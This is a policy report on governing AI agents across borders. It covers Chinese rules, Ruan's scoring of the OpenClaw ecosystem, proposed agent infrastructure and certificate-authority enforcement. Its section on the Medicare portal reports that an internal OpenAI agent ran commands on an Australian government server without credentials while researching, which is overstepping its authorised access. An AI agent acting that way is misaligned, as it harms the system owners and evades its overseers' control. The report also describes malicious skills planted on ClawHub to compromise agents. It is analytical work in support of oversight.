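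China also has binding rules, but they cover some agents and not others. In July, it began to regulate AI services that imitate a human personality and offer lasting emotional contact. These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude work assistants and customer service without such contact, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. An AI travel agent would normally fall outside them. Enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, mainly because of requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Kurtz and Krawiecka write that amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law extended its reach abroad from January. Under that law, authorities can freeze the assets of foreigners who endanger Chinese networks.

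Someone suing over a software agent in China would generally have to show that its provider was at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that applies this rule to generative AI software. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to that of users. California's ban on the autonomy defence points in a similar direction, so courts in rival countries may treat autonomous agents more alike than their governments' policies suggest.

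### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia tested cross-border governance. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a government health institute, but failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or personal information.

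OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the national cyber security centre received a report the same day, as Coker (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the official who coordinates the response to cyber incidents nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

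| Period | Days | What was happening | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Neither side had recorded the breach | Monitoring that could detect it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia | A duty to report by a deadline |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning moved slowly through the government | A channel to the right officials |

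A reporting duty would have removed only part of the delay. EU data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report many data breaches. If Australia had applied the same deadline to AI incidents, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did, but still eight weeks after the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A reporting duty therefore has to apply to the developer, but it works only if the developer looks for such incidents. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past agent activity and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

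The agent got in without credentials, so better ones would not have stopped it. If OpenAI had made the agent sign its requests, the signatures might have helped Services Australia find the agent's visits in its own logs and identify whom to contact.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. As a result, officials did not consider the wider consequences early on.

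In criminal law, the border may have been less of an obstacle than the need to prove intent. Australia's computer offences can cover acts abroad if their results occur in Australia, but they generally require a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen the portal as a target. The review therefore suggested that the government consider a new offence, under which a company could be guilty if its model caused harm and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

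Within a week of the breach becoming public, Australia ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and both it and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not "rapidly" report cyber incidents. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

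The regulator will still need some leverage over foreign companies. To increase it, the review recommended encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia. OpenAI also has customers and a reputation to protect there. None of this would help against a small foreign operator with no business in Australia, which could ignore both the reporting duty and the fine. Australia would then need help from the country where the operator is based.

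### Recognising each other's checks

Countries could arrange that help through mutual recognition, in which each accepts credentials or audits that another has approved. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, for example, a public service in one member state must accept a person's electronic ID from another state if the ID scheme is secure enough for that service. A state first has to submit its scheme to the others for review, and it can be liable if its failures cause damage. A similar arrangement for agents would let the booking service in Brazil rely on a company credential from Singapore without having to investigate the issuer.

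The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement does something similar for security tests of products such as firewalls. Its members, which include the United States, Germany, Singapore and Australia, assess each other's certification bodies and accept each other's certificates, but since 2014 they have generally accepted only certificates for basic levels of testing or for jointly agreed requirements. Each certificate also applies to a particular version of a product, and an agent that can install new skills every day would soon differ from the version that the auditors tested.

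Mutual recognition works best between countries with similar rules and some trust in each other's officials. Germany and Singapore could probably agree on who may certify a travel-booking agent's spending controls. The United States and China seem much less likely to accept each other's security audits.

### One format, many laws

Countries that do not trust each other's judgement can still use the same technical standard, as they do with passports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the format of machine-readable passports, and the issuing country signs the data on the chip. A border officer in any country can check the signature and then apply that country's own rules on whom to admit.

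Applied to agents, this would mean a common format for identity, delegation and audit records, with each country deciding what an agent may do. This requires less of governments than mutual recognition does, because they need to agree on the format and have a reliable way to get each other's public keys, but don't need to agree on spending limits or privacy. A common format doesn't resolve the conflict over evidence, because a German court can't use a log that the operator is not allowed to send.

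China's standard makes the choice more urgent. If Chinese agents carry one kind of identity and agents elsewhere use WIMSE or Web Bot Auth, services that deal with both will need software to translate between them. A large booking service can manage this, but whoever runs the translator also has to vouch that no information was lost, such as a spending limit for which the second format has no field.

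### A treaty body for agents

Aviation also offers a precedent for the third approach. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, the country where an aircraft crashes opens an investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can take part and are expected to supply relevant information. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Under similar rules, Australia would have led an investigation into the Medicare breach with US participation, and a government would have had an agreed channel for the first warning.

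Aviation has some advantages for international governance that agents lack. Every aircraft on an international flight has exactly one nationality, painted on its side, while an agent can run on servers in several countries. Crashes are also obvious, whereas OpenAI took weeks to find out what its own agent had done. Finally, ICAO depends on nearly every country being a member, and the Framework Convention on AI has yet to reach five ratifications.

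Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight in a joint statement at the UN in September 2026, three days before Albanese announced the breach. But agreeing on an oversight body's powers takes much longer than signing a statement. A narrower treaty could require countries only to name a contact point for agent incidents and pass on warnings within a fixed time. That would have dealt with the nine-day delay in Canberra without requiring countries to agree on values.

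### Surveillance and exclusion

A common identity system could also give governments a new way to watch people or shut them out. If a state runs the registry and sees each use of a credential, it can learn much about an agent's principal without searching a home or asking a court. The risk is most obvious with a national identity system in China, but the US government could also demand records from a registry under its control.

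An agent registry would also let governments exclude agents, which requires even less information. In March 2022, the EU barred several Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Supporters saw this as a justified response to the invasion of Ukraine, but it also showed that governments can use shared infrastructure to impose sanctions. With a registry, a government could refuse credentials to a dissident's agent or to every agent from a rival country, and services that admitted only registered agents would then enforce the ban automatically.

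Technical design can reduce the surveillance risk. A border officer can check a passport's signature without contacting the country that issued it, so the issuer does not learn where its citizens travel. Services could check agents' credentials in the same way. Revocation makes this harder, because a service that asks the issuer before every order whether a credential is still valid gives the issuer a record of the agent's activities. The issuer can instead publish a list of revoked credentials for services to download, although revocations then take effect later.

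Exclusion is harder to prevent by design, because any system that can shut out a fraudster can also shut out a dissident. Services could accept credentials from issuers in several countries, so no single government's refusal would be final. That would protect a dissident whose agent can get a credential abroad, but a fraudster could use the same route.

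## Do the existing pieces add up to an architecture?

Most of the parts that could have prevented or remedied the overspending already exist in some form. Card issuers can cap spending, courts can order refunds, and the IETF has drafts on identity, delegation and audit records. But different organisations made these parts for different purposes, so they may not work together.

A list of parts also can't show what is missing from it without some account of what governance requires. The eight functions applied to the trip are one such account. In April 2026, Ruan took another from sociology and used it to look for gaps in the OpenClaw ecosystem.

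### Sixteen institutions from one theory

Talcott Parsons, the sociologist on whom Ruan relies, argued that every viable society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, keep its members working together, and preserve its values. He then applied these four needs within each of the four corresponding areas of society, which gives sixteen institutions. A government, for example, needs money and staff, a way to carry out decisions, a way to bring different interests together, and principles that justify its authority. The last column of the table shows how many of four questions OpenClaw passed for each institution.

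| Area | Institution | What it would do for agents | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Investment | Raise and allocate money for agents and shared infrastructure | 1 |
| | Production | Check that skills work and are not malicious | 2 |
| | Entrepreneurship | Encourage and oversee new combinations of skills | 1 |
| | Economic commitments | Hold operators to shared standards | 1 |
| Government | Administration | Fund and staff the governing bodies | 0 |
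| | Executive | Carry out policy and respond to incidents | 2 |
| | Legislature | Turn proposals into binding decisions | 1 |
| | Constitution | Define what agents may do and how the rules can change | 0 |
| Community | Interests | Hear competing groups and mediate between them | 0 |
| | Citizenship and enforcement | Give members rights and duties, and punish violations | 2 |
| | Judiciary | Settle disputes and hear appeals | 0 |
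| | Membership standards | Decide who may belong and verify who they are | 1 |
| Values | Education | Certify that agents and skills are safe and trustworthy | 0 |
| | Kinship and socialisation | Pass the ecosystem's norms on to new agents | 0 |
| | Moral community | Turn informal norms into a process that people can oversee | 1 |
| | Ultimate values | State the core values and detect drift away from them | 0 |

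Such a grid can reveal gaps that a list of known dangers might miss. Someone who lists the attacks on ClawHub will think of malware scanning, but perhaps not of the developer whose harmless skill the scanner removes by mistake. An empty row for a judiciary prompts the reader to ask how that developer could appeal.

### Twelve out of 64

For each institution, Ruan asked whether OpenClaw had infrastructure for it, whether any mechanism was working, whether the institution coordinated with others, and whether it rested on stated values or standards. This made 64 yes-or-no questions in total. A yes required either a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, as well as documented use and a governance purpose. Discussions on Reddit and Discord did not count because people use those sites for many things besides governance.

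Citizenship and enforcement scored two out of four. ClawHub checked skills with the malware scanner VirusTotal and automatically hid suspicious ones, so it had infrastructure and a working mechanism. But enforcement was not connected to an appeals body or to financial penalties, and it had no principle for matching the penalty to the offence.

OpenClaw passed 12 questions in all. Ruan also identified eight borderline cases, which count as failures in the strict column below and as passes in the generous column.

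| Question | Strict | Published | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Working mechanism | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Coordination | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Stated values | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 11 of 64 (17%) | 12 of 64 (19%) | 19 of 64 (30%) |

The attack that put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub illustrates what Ruan means by coordination. OpenClaw's developers responded by adding the scanner and hiding bad skills. The attacker lost no money and could return with any GitHub account more than a week old. In a coordinated ecosystem, discovering the malicious skills would also have led to a ban tied to a lasting identity, the loss of a deposit, and a rule change to prevent similar attacks.

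### Checking the score

Ruan's abstract gives coverage as "at most 19%", but the generous scoring gives 30 percent, and another passage calls 19 percent a lower bound. The paper also states that coordination is zero even under generous scoring, but two of the borderline cases concern coordination. One is the link between VirusTotal and ClawHub, in which a scan leads to the removal of a skill, a small but real connection between detecting a problem and acting on it. The main text cites the legislature as an institution that scores zero, but the results table gives it one point for MoltDAO, an experimental voting project.

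The change in working mechanisms matters more because it weakens Ruan's central finding, that OpenClaw has plenty of infrastructure and almost no active governance. Under generous scoring the two are nearly equal, at 9 and 8. Some of the generous readings are strained, such as one that treats the foundation behind a payment protocol as a body that decides how agents' capital is used. The published score is therefore probably closer to the truth, but only the lack of stated values and the near-absence of coordination hold up under every scoring.

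Two raters answered the 64 questions independently, and Ruan reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The paper describes eight initial disagreements, which leaves 56 agreements out of 64, or 0.875. If the raters split the disputed cases evenly, each answered yes 15 times and no 49 times. Chance agreement would then be (15/64)² + (49/64)² ≈ 0.64, and kappa would be (0.875 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.65, which is still respectable. However, both raters had training in Parsons's theory, so their agreement is evidence that they applied the grid consistently, not that the grid contains the right questions.

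The score also covers only one ecosystem, as it was in March 2026. The foundation that now looks after OpenClaw had been announced but was not yet operating, so the administration score may be out of date. Ruan acknowledges the limits of a single case and predicts that at least three of four ecosystems that grew without planned institutions would score below 25 percent on both government and values. An ecosystem that scored above 50 percent on both would count against the theory. OpenClaw scored 19 percent on government and 6 percent on values, but these scores cannot confirm the prediction, which was based on OpenClaw.

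Ruan looked only for institutions that belong to the ecosystem, and this omission may matter more than any of these errors. It led Ruan to give the judiciary a score of zero and compare OpenClaw to "a city with police but no courts", but OpenClaw's users live in countries that have courts. When Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of its agents' access keys, the agents had no appeals process, as Ruan observes, but in many countries their owners could have complained to a data protection authority. Courts and regulators may be slow or hard to reach from abroad, but that calls for different remedies than if they didn't exist.

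### Five frameworks on the same grid

Ruan also used the grid to compare five existing frameworks. NIST's agent standards initiative and the Berkeley risk profile are each strong in 3 of the 16 cells, Singapore's framework in 4, the EU's AI Act in 11 and the Council of Europe's convention in 12. Even counting partial coverage, the five together leave the investment and kinship cells empty. Ruan adds that an ecosystem that followed all five would still lack links between the cells.

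These scores are not comparable with OpenClaw's, because a mechanism in OpenClaw needed a record of use, while a framework could earn a strong rating for its text. The convention, for example, is rated strong on the judiciary although it creates no court. It is also not yet in force, so almost none of its 12 strong ratings would pass the test for documented use.

Ruan also writes that the convention and the Berkeley profile together would cover at most fourteen cells, missing only investment and kinship. By the paper's own lists, they cover thirteen, because neither deals with economic commitments. The Berkeley profile gives engineers far more practical advice than the convention but adds no cells, which suggests that counting cells reveals little.

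The claim about missing links is also too strong. Ruan's appendix describes how Singapore's framework provides a path for escalating problems from day-to-day operations, and how the convention connects national oversight bodies with remedies and enforcement. These links run inside companies and between governments. A more accurate conclusion is that none of the five frameworks connects operators who have no relationship with each other, which is the connection the trip needed.

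It is also doubtful that the two empty cells point to real needs. In Ruan's account of kinship, the principal raises an agent somewhat like a parent, and agents with the same principal form a family. But the practical proposals are only that, before an agent enters a shared space, someone should test its behaviour, record its model, operator and skills, and have its principal accept the rules. A marketplace could do this as part of registration and certification, without an institution for kinship. Investment is similar, since banks and investors already allocate capital. An agent ecosystem needs its own treasury mainly if it has governing bodies to pay for. Ruan estimates that the first of these could operate on $1 million to $5 million a year, which the large companies behind the protocols could easily afford.

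Ruan's roadmap introduces citizenship and enforcement in the first stage but the judiciary only in the third. An ecosystem that followed it would therefore go through a period of enforcement without a judiciary, which Ruan warns could exclude agents and leave them no way to contest the decision. Building a simple appeals process at the same time as the first sanctions would avoid this.

Ruan, the paper's only author, works at the NetX Foundation. Many of the proposed remedies rely on blockchains: they record identities on a public ledger and use deposits that code can confiscate. None of the sixteen functions requires a blockchain, so a reader can accept the diagnosis but prefer to record identities in a company register and hold deposits in an ordinary bank account.

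### Finish the identity standards

Engineers who think most of the pieces already exist would mainly build on existing identity standards, as would NIST and the OpenID Foundation. This approach suits a company that runs its own agents, because its managers already make the rules and settle disputes. For the trip, better standards would help to attribute, limit and record the orders. They would not determine who owes the extra 300 euros, and their designers do not claim otherwise. Ruan's objection that such work is incomplete is therefore fair only if someone presents it as a full system of governance.

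### Build traffic lights for agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, begin with the encounters between agents. Developers can train an agent to follow instructions, but that does not fully settle how it will deal with agents built by others. Road safety likewise depends on driving lessons and also on traffic lights and speed cameras. Their equivalent of traffic lights is "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agents that influence what agents can do and what happens afterwards. They describe nine kinds:

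| Purpose | Kinds of infrastructure |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Links to legal identities, certificates, and identifiers for each running agent |
| Interaction | Separate channels for agents, oversight by people or software, communication protocols, and commitment devices |
| Response | Incident reporting and rollbacks |

Several of these go beyond the identity standards. A separate channel is an entrance for agents only, which a booking service could close during an attack while people continue to book by hand. A commitment device makes a promise enforceable. For the trip, an escrow service could hold the traveller's 1,000 euros and release money only for orders that still fit within the total. A rollback reverses a completed action, so it could cancel the second booking even if every earlier check had failed.

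Chan and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of rollbacks. Merchants find it hard to predict demand if customers' agents can cancel at any time. Operators may also supervise their agents less carefully if someone else pays for undoing the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, where the user pays a premium or a share of the cost. Some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, cannot be undone.

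Certificates can also make matters worse. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking them. Edelman found in a 2009 study that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. A similar certifier for agents might still earn points on Ruan's grid for having infrastructure and issuing certificates, because the grid counts institutions without measuring whether they do any good.

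Chan and colleagues do not rank the nine kinds, but they point out that an identifier is useful only once other parties recognise it, while oversight and rollbacks help even the first operator to adopt them. For anyone with a limited budget, this would favour beginning with tools that are useful without wider adoption, whereas Ruan would begin with a constitution that many parties have to accept.

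*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace a misbehaving agent through the company that supplies it, which reduces the need for universal registration. An investigator places distinctive words or ideas in text that the agent will read, and the company searches for them on its own systems. In tests with agents that were not trying to hide, detection with simple word markers was nearly perfect. Markers based on meaning survived attempts to remove them, because an agent that filtered them out did its task less well. The method identifies owners only when there is a reason to look, which is better for privacy than a permanent public identifier. But it needs a supplier willing to search, so it would probably fail to identify someone running a downloaded model at home.

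### Let software check the law

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a larger design from November 2026, starts with the registry that Blycha and colleagues want. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has also proposed such a registry. AULA is meant to make law operate as fast as agents do. Each registered agent carries "smart legal instruments", Blycha and colleagues' term for legal documents that software can evaluate while the agent acts. A further clause can bring in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply at that moment.

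For the trip, one instrument could cap all orders made under the traveller's authority at 1,000 euros in total. Software would check the cap before each order, and the second order would fail the check. If an agent kept breaking its terms, revocation would end its legal authority, which Blycha and colleagues call the legal kill switch. The design also covers who owns the data and value that agents produce, which the other approaches mostly ignore.

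The spending clause is easy to apply because it contains a number. A duty to take reasonable care requires judgement, and so does choosing between German and Brazilian law. Lawyers can argue over such questions for months, but AULA would need an answer before the order goes through. Software could apply the simple clauses and send the rest to a person, but those orders would then have to wait for the person's decision.

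Putting the spending limit in a legal instrument makes it easier to prove and enforce, but doesn't remove the need for a shared running total.

Blycha and colleagues argue that any economy in which people and autonomous machines both take part first needs infrastructure of this kind. This seems too strong, since agents already buy things and courts already hold companies responsible for their agents. They are more modest about their own design, and list participants who stay outside the framework among its limits. Their open questions include who governs the registry, what basis it has in legislation, how it would withstand attack, and whether it works in practice.

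### Many centres instead of one

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources that anyone can use up, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. Economists had often assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took control. Ostrom found communities that had managed theirs successfully for generations, and identified eight principles that they tended to follow. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists them:

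- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing those rules
- monitors who are accountable to the users
- penalties that grow with the offence
- quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to govern themselves
- several layers of organisation for larger systems

The last principle leads to polycentric governance, in which many bodies each govern a part and none has authority over everything. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to pools of training data, model weights and computing power. The paper also distinguishes a governed commons from open access, where nobody controls who takes what. ClawHub was close to open access. The traveller's budget is also a shared resource, though a small one, and it lacked a rule for dividing the money, a monitor,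 and a penalty for exceeding the total, all of which are on Ostrom's list.

*AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a constitution for agent economies, cites experiments by Ostrom's teams in which people shared a resource. Groups that could not communicate achieved 37 percent of the possible benefit, while those that could talk repeatedly and punish members under their own rules achieved 97 to 100 percent. Dante repeated the experiment in 2025 with five AI agents, which reached 100 percent when they could make agreements and impose sanctions but failed when they could only talk. Five agents in a laboratory are weak evidence about the open internet, but the result suggests that relying on unenforced promises between agents is risky.

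Polycentric governance fits the trip fairly well. The card issuer can cap the total, the booking service can refuse an operator, a travel regulator can discipline the start-up, and a court can award damages. These bodies exist and need not agree on a constitution. Reid and colleagues expect that if anything governs agents in open environments, it will be an arrangement like this. But they also look for risks that no existing actor can control, and having many bodies does not guarantee that any of them will deal with a given problem.

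Ostrom's communities also had advantages that agent operators lack. Villagers who shared an irrigation canal knew each other and expected to meet again next season. An operator can work with a stranger once and come back under another name. Ostrom's principles therefore suit a marketplace with members, deposits and repeated business much better than they suit chance encounters on the open internet.

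Ruan counts eight of the sixteen cells as covered by Ostrom's principles, but none of the four concerned with values. Ruan treats this as independent support for the finding that values are the biggest gap. But the omission of values from Ostrom's principles doesn't show that an ecosystem needs institutions for them. It could equally suggest that such institutions are unnecessary, since Ostrom's communities lasted for generations and her principles include none. Ruan's better argument is that those communities already shared values, while agents belonging to strangers may not.

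### Which gaps depend on the theory

The table compares the five approaches on the eight functions. A cell describes what an approach proposes, whether or not anyone has built it.

| Function | Identity standards | Agent infrastructure | AULA | Ostrom's principles | Ruan's grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute an act | Credentials | Identifiers and links to legal persons | Registry | Clear boundaries | Membership standards |
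| Limit it | Tokens and narrowed delegation | Oversight and commitment devices | Clauses checked as the agent acts | Rules for using the resource | Constitution |
| Record it | Audit trails | Oversight logs and incident reports | Governance records | Monitoring | Audit trails, as part of enforcement |
| Make rules | Only for the protocols | Not covered | Existing law and contracts | Users help to change the rules | Legislature |
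| Enforce them | Revocation | Closing the agents' channel | Revocation | Growing penalties | Citizenship and enforcement |
| Settle disputes | Not covered | A third party can trigger a rollback | Existing courts | Quick and cheap procedures | Judiciary |
| Compensate harm | Not covered | Rollbacks and insurance | Shows who is liable | No principle for it | No institution for it |
| Answer to those affected | Not covered | Anyone can report an incident | Existing courts and legislatures | A say for users, but not for outsiders | Legislature and forums |

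All five approaches provide some way to attribute, limit and record agents' actions and to enforce rules, which suggests that these needs do not depend on a particular theory of society. The approaches also have broadly the same gap, since none can yet reliably connect a stranger's agent to a person who will answer for it. NIST has put off the problem of outside agents, Chan and colleagues find no system comparable to website login for agents dealing with each other, and Ruan found no working membership standards in OpenClaw. AULA's registry would make the connection only for agents that join it.

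The other common gap is between discovering a problem and doing something about it. Chan and colleagues note that several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but that no mechanism commits a government or the industry to respond. The engineers working on audit trails leave live enforcement to others, and Blycha and colleagues leave open who would govern their registry. Ruan describes the same gap in more theoretical language when scoring coordination, but the gap exists whether or not one accepts Parsons.

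The approaches differ most on values and rule-making. Only Ruan considers an ecosystem incomplete without institutions to preserve values and socialise new agents. AULA would take its values from existing law, and the identity standards leave them to whoever uses the protocol. Only Parsons's theory treats kinship, entrepreneurship and a treasury as missing. Ownership of what agents produce is a gap mainly for AULA. The absence of these things does not explain why the traveller lost 300 euros, though they may all be worth having.

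Whether a court is missing depends on whether national courts count. Ruan finds no court inside the ecosystem, while AULA relies on national courts. The difference matters little for a 300-euro dispute between parties in Germany and Singapore, because going to court would cost more than the claim is worth. Existing courts may be enough for a large company with lawyers in both countries.

Compensation is the clearest gap. The sixteen institutions include one for kinship but none for paying people who suffer a loss, and Ostrom's eight principles also omit it. A forfeited deposit punishes the operator, but the traveller gets the money only if a rule requires it. Chan and colleagues come closest to addressing this, with rollbacks and insurance. The existing pieces also do little for people who never joined the ecosystem. Ostrom's users have a say because they depend on the resource, but a rejected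 loan applicant may not know that agents were involved.

The pieces come close to an architecture inside one company, because the company controls them all. A marketplace that controls its own membership could build one by adding contracts, deposits and an appeals process. On the open internet, the booking service may discover that the start-up's agent hands out the same budget twice and refuse its next order, yet still have nobody to report it to with the power to stop the agent from doing the same elsewhere.

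## Who would run the registries, withdraw credentials and enforce the rules?

When a browser maker stops trusting a certificate issuer, its browser rejects that issuer's certificates, so a careless issuer can lose its business within weeks. Nobody has comparable power over agents. Ruan blames an "institutional vacuum" for three failures around OpenClaw and Moltbook in early 2026: leaked access tokens, malicious skills, and agents that their owners left open to the internet. But in each case somebody had some power to act, so the failures also show which powers exist and which are missing.

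### Three failures and who could act

The tokens leaked from Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site sent every visitor a database key. This is normally harmless because the database limits what the key can access, but Moltbook had not set those limits. Anyone could read the tokens of 1.5 million agents, impersonate those agents, and rewrite posts that other agents would read. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the maintainer closed the last gap just over three hours later. Wiz had no authority over Moltbook, but one person controlled the only database, so persuading that person was enough. However, some agents had sent each other OpenAI keys in private messages, and only OpenAI or the keys' owners could cancel those.

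The malicious skills were on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills there found 341, or 12 percent, to be malicious. A typical one included instructions to first install another program, which then stole passwords. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so the share had fallen to about 8 percent. The 1,184 that Ruan cites comes from a different count, which VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes to researchers who traced the packages to 12 accounts. Koi sells protection against such skills, but other security firms found the same campaign.

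OpenClaw controlled the registry and could block downloads, but warned that its VirusTotal scans were "not a silver bullet". Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. In one, the attacker had added 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. But it could not switch off other people's servers, and one that had supplied malware to the first wave was still running more than three months after researchers exposed it.

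Deleting a skill also leaves copies of it online. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a later campaign against coding agents. The attacker's original account had disappeared, but 487 public code repositories still carried the malware on 26 November. Another marketplace still listed one of the skills, with passing marks from three separate security audits.

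Nobody could fix the third failure centrally. OpenClaw's default settings made its control panel reachable from outside the owner's computer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Someone who found an unprotected panel could read the owner's stored passwords and give the agent orders, as a researcher demonstrated in January (MITRE, 2026). SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the firm found more than 40,000 exposed copies in its first day of scanning and classed 35.4 percent as vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 63 percent for the same firm's research. The two figures may reflect different dates or definitions, so the number of exposed copies is probably more reliable than either percentage.

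The number of vulnerable copies of a program normally falls after a warning as people install fixes, but for OpenClaw it kept rising because new users joined faster than existing users fixed their copies. OpenClaw could change the default settings for new copies, but owners had to fix existing copies themselves.

| Failure | Who could act | What they controlled | What they could not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
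| Leaked tokens | Moltbook's maintainer | The database | Keys to other companies' services |
| Malicious skills | OpenClaw | The registry | Copies elsewhere and the attackers' servers |
| Exposed agents | Each owner | One computer | Everyone else's |

### How the web polices its certificates

When a browser connects to the booking service, the service presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to its web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address. The browser accepts a certificate only if it traces back to an authority on a built-in list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the lists that most people's browsers use. The authorities on these lists are the web's trust anchors.

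An industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, writes the basic rules, and both certificate authorities and browser makers must approve a change. The Forum cannot punish anyone, but browser makers enforce the rules by threatening to remove an authority from their lists of trusted authorities. Public transparency logs, like those proposed for agents' audit records, help them find violations. Since 2018 Chrome has refused new certificates missing from these logs, so the owner of a web address can search for certificates it never requested.

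Cancelling a single certificate works less well, because browsers do not always check for cancellations. The Forum therefore cut the maximum lifetime of new certificates to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 days in 2029.

### DigiNotar and Symantec

The Dutch authority DigiNotar lost its place on the lists in 2011:

1. In June an intruder broke into its systems, and in July used them to issue a false certificate for Google's addresses. The intruder issued more than 500 false certificates in all.
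2. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July. It cancelled the false certificates it found, but missed the Google one and did not warn the public.
3. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.
4. In late August a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in record of the keys that Google really used.
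5. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar on 29 August, 41 days after it had discovered the break-in. The Dutch government, which relied on the company for its own websites, took over its operations.
6. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

Symantec was a harder case because of its size. By Google's estimate, it had issued about 30 percent of all valid certificates in 2015.

1. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for its own address in the public logs, which Symantec employees had issued as a test.
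2. Symantec first admitted to 23 such test certificates, but further searches raised the number above 2,500. Google then required it to log every new certificate.
3. In January 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates in the logs, some of them issued by a Symantec partner in South Korea.
4. In March Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise its partners properly, which cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated.
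5. Google and Mozilla announced a timetable for removing Symantec, which sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.
6. Chrome stopped accepting the old certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018.

Enforcement worked against both DigiNotar and Symantec because a few browser makers controlled access to nearly all the web's users. Site owners had to comply, or visitors would have seen a warning instead of the site. The threat was credible even against Symantec because its customers could buy certificates elsewhere, and the browser makers gave them more than a year to switch. Enforcement also depended on someone detecting the breaches. An alert user and a feature that protected only a few sites exposed DigiNotar, while anyone could have found Symantec's mistakes in the logs.

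This power can be abused. Google had announced its own certificate authority two months before it proposed restricting Symantec, so it was judging a competitor. Abuse is unlikely in this case because the evidence was public and Mozilla reached similar conclusions, but no independent body heard an appeal.

The system also polices issuers rather than websites. A fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate because the certificate shows only who controls the address. A similar system for agents could exclude an issuer that vouched for shell companies without checking them, but it would do nothing about the start-up whose agent gave two other agents the same budget unless the credential's rules also covered conduct.

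### Private issuers under public oversight

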